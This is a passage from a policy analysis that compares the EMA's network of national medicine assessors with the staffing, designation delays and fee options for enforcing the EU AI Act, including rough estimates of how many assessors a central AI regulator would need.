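| Germany | €30.9 million | €0.37 |
| Netherlands | €26.4 million | €1.46 |
| Sweden | €22.3 million | €2.11 |
| France | €18.0 million | €0.26 |
| Italy | €8.5 million | €0.14 |
| Croatia | €4.6 million | €1.18 |
| Malta | €1.5 million | €2.63 |
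| Romania | €1.0 million | €0.05 |
| Bulgaria | €61,000 | €0.01 |
| Cyprus | €3,500 | under €0.01 |

Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden received just over a third of the money, while Cyprus, Bulgaria, Luxembourg, Greece and Romania together received less than 1%.

Population explains little of the difference in earnings between countries. Sweden earned more than twice as much as Italy, which has over five times as many people. The pay does not explain it either. Bulgaria did almost none of the work, even though the rate is the same everywhere and the work should be most profitable where salaries are low. Croatia, which joined the EU six years after Bulgaria, earned 75 times as much. The most likely explanation is that an agency can lead cases only once it has a core of experienced assessors, which money alone does not seem to build, and that a good record then helps it win more.

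The system depends on a few agencies, and Brexit removed one of the busiest. By most estimates, the British agency had done around a fifth of the work on human medicines. In 2018 the EMA transferred more than 370 medicines from British rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs to colleagues in other countries. It also had to move from London to Amsterdam, expected to lose about 30% of its staff, and suspended less urgent work such as writing some of its guidelines. It still rents its old London offices, on a lease that runs until 2039 and has no break clause.

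Assessments of new medicines continued after the UK left the EU. The EMA had more than two years' notice, and the other national agencies already employed people who knew the procedure. An AI network that relied on two or three strong authorities would have no such reserve of trained staff. It could lose one of those authorities even if no country left the EU, for example if a government cut its authority's budget.

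### Shorter deadlines with the same people

At a conference in May 2026, a member of the audience asked regulators whether they would add staff to meet the shorter deadlines in the new medicines law. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports their answers:

- Alberto Gañan Jimenez of the EMA described a review of the national agencies' capacity and a programme called IncreaseNET, which trains new assessors.
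- Marta Marcelino of the Portuguese agency wanted assessors to ask only the questions that matter for the decision. Marcelino added that regulators will be able to stop the review of an immature application within 90 days.
- Ivica Malnar of the Croatian agency thought the network flexible enough to cope, at least with assessing the quality of medicines.
- Sabine Haubenreisser of the EMA asked companies to apply on the date they had promised. National agencies reserve a team for each application, and if it arrives late, the team cannot easily take other work.

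Nobody gave a number for extra staff. Some evidence suggests that better management can save time. The average clock-stop fell by 46 days between 2022 and 2025, to 159 days, after EMA committees became stricter about extensions. But most of that saving came from companies answering sooner, whereas the new law shortens the time assessors have.

Idle teams would probably be a bigger problem for an AI regulator, because software companies often change their release dates at short notice. The regulator could charge a provider that misses its slot.

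### Who is available for AI

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but several of its units promote AI research and investment instead of enforcing the law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 people in July 2026. The Office now also has to supervise the AI systems that the 2026 amendments assigned to it. By comparison, the EMA has 92 of its own staff working on applications for new human medicines, in addition to the national assessors.

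The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money, staff and equipment, but does not say how much is enough. Many governments did not even designate the authorities by the deadline of 2 August 2025. For *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto (2025) searched government websites, press articles and legal blogs from February to July 2025, using machine translation where necessary. As of 23 July, 13 member states had not announced their authorities, and 21 had not put forward an implementing law.

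Pinto compared the plans of the other 14 and, like interface, found that most split market surveillance among existing bodies. Two of the plans were unofficial, since Bulgaria's came from a small party in parliament and Germany's was a draft from before the 2025 election. The search could not find unpublished government decisions, so the true position may have been slightly better.

The count of national contact points that Gao cited, eight out of 27 member states, comes from a briefing that EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, published on 18 March 2026. EPRS took the figure from the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which still had eight entries in April. Three of them, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, awaited final national adoption, so only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had a settled contact point.

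None of the four countries that earn most from the EMA was on the list. A country missing from the list may still have AI inspectors, because its government may have chosen its authorities without finishing the formalities. But an authority without a legal mandate will struggle to get a budget or hire anyone. In *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that officials worry about limited capacity and differences between national systems, and expect no quick solution.

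*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. It found that delays in setting up national authorities and unclear coordination with the EU were making the Act harder to apply. A white paper by Hacker and colleagues, based on the same interviews, reports complaints that companies had nobody to contact and that notified bodies were short of capacity. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment technology firm Empion said that companies that try to comply are at a disadvantage, while "others simply ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet".

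This is useful evidence of how companies experience the delay, but weak evidence of how many inspectors the authorities have or need. The sample was small, the German AI Association supported the study, and the participants came from companies and civil society, not from the authorities.

The study recommends unified oversight structures, more institutional capacity in the medium term, and greater reliance on the rules of each sector. Relying more on sector rules could reduce the number of staff needed. The online bank N26 told the researchers that about 90% of the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps with German risk-management rules for banks. If that is right, financial supervisors could check most of a credit scorer's paperwork with their existing staff. But the remaining 10% may include the hardest part, which is deciding whether the scorer discriminates.

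### How many assessors a central regulator would need

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave 111 opinions in 2025. Its *Human medicines* also counts 20 withdrawals, which brings the total to 131 completed applications, though another EMA summary counts 22 withdrawals. The agency's own 92 staff did part of the work, and it paid national agencies €44.9 million for the rest. As a rough estimate, that sum pays for about 374 national assessors if each costs €120,000 a year including overheads.

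(92 + 374) ÷ 131 ≈ 3.6 person-years per application

No reliable count of high-risk AI systems seems to exist, and the published estimates are only percentages. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies use AI, examined 106 corporate systems and classified 18% as high-risk, but could not classify another 40%.

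Suppose that 50,000 AI systems are on sale or in use in the EU. This is a guess. The Commission's range then gives 2,500 to 7,500 high-risk systems. Suppose also that each assessment takes as much work as one for a medicine, and that the regulator repeats it every four years, the longest that a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last. The number of full-time staff is then:

systems × share assessed centrally × 3.6 ÷ 4

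| Share assessed centrally | If there are 2,500 high-risk systems | If there are 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,250 | 6,750 |
| One in ten | 225 | 675 |
| One in a hundred | 23 | 68 |

The result depends most on the guess of 50,000, because that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what counts as one system. A hiring tool that 200 employers use with different settings could be one system or 200.

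The amount of work each system would require is also uncertain. In a small sample that the EMA considers unrepresentative, rapporteurs' teams spent an average of 277 hours on an application to add a new use to an existing medicine, and co-rapporteurs' teams spent 135. The total is about a quarter of one person's working year. If assessing a hiring tool took no longer, the regulator would need only about a fourteenth of the staff in the table.

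However, the table covers only assessment. By the same method, all the work that the EMA and the national agencies do together takes nearly six times as many people as their work on new human medicines alone. If AI were similar, a regulator that authorised one system in a hundred would need roughly 130 to 400 people, and one that authorised one in ten would need 1,300 to 4,000. For comparison, the whole EMA system has about 2,700 people, counted in the same way. Authorising all high-risk systems centrally is therefore unrealistic unless the assessments are very light, but authorising a short list of them looks affordable.

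The first years would be easier than these figures suggest, because of the AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale.

### Who should pay

Assessing a new human medicine costs the EMA about €600,000, including payments to national agencies. Few ten-person software firms could pay that much. An AI regulator could give small firms a discount, as the EMA does, but a small firm's hiring tool may screen millions of people and take as much work to assess as a large company's.

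A fee based on the number of people a system assesses would be fairer. At ten cents per applicant, the provider of a tool that screens 5 million people a year would pay €500,000, and the provider of one that screens 10,000 would pay €1,000. Providers could pass the fee on to employers, who would hardly notice it.

The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, partly according to their number of users. An AI regulator should avoid two faults in that fee. The fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and many AI companies make losses. The Commission also put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act, so the General Court annulled Meta's and TikTok's fees in September 2025. Lawmakers should put the method for an AI fee in the regulation itself.

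Fees can also affect a regulator's independence. A drug company pays for the assessment whether or not it succeeds, so the application fee gives the EMA little reason to be lenient. But annual fees come only from medicines already on the market, so a regulator that depends on them earns more if it approves more products. A charge per applicant would have the same effect. The European Central Bank avoids this problem in banking supervision by working out its total costs and dividing them among the banks. If an AI regulator did the same, approving another system would reduce every other provider's share without increasing the regulator's budget.

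Fees cannot pay for the first assessors, however, because the regulator has to train them before it can accept any applications. The EU budget would have to cover the first few years. Some of that money should go to authorities with no experience with AI, so that their staff can join teams led by more experienced countries. Under the AI Act, by contrast, member states may have to pay for advice from the scientific panel, which could discourage the countries with the fewest specialists from asking for help. The panel also has at most 60 experts, while the EMA can draw on more than 5,000.
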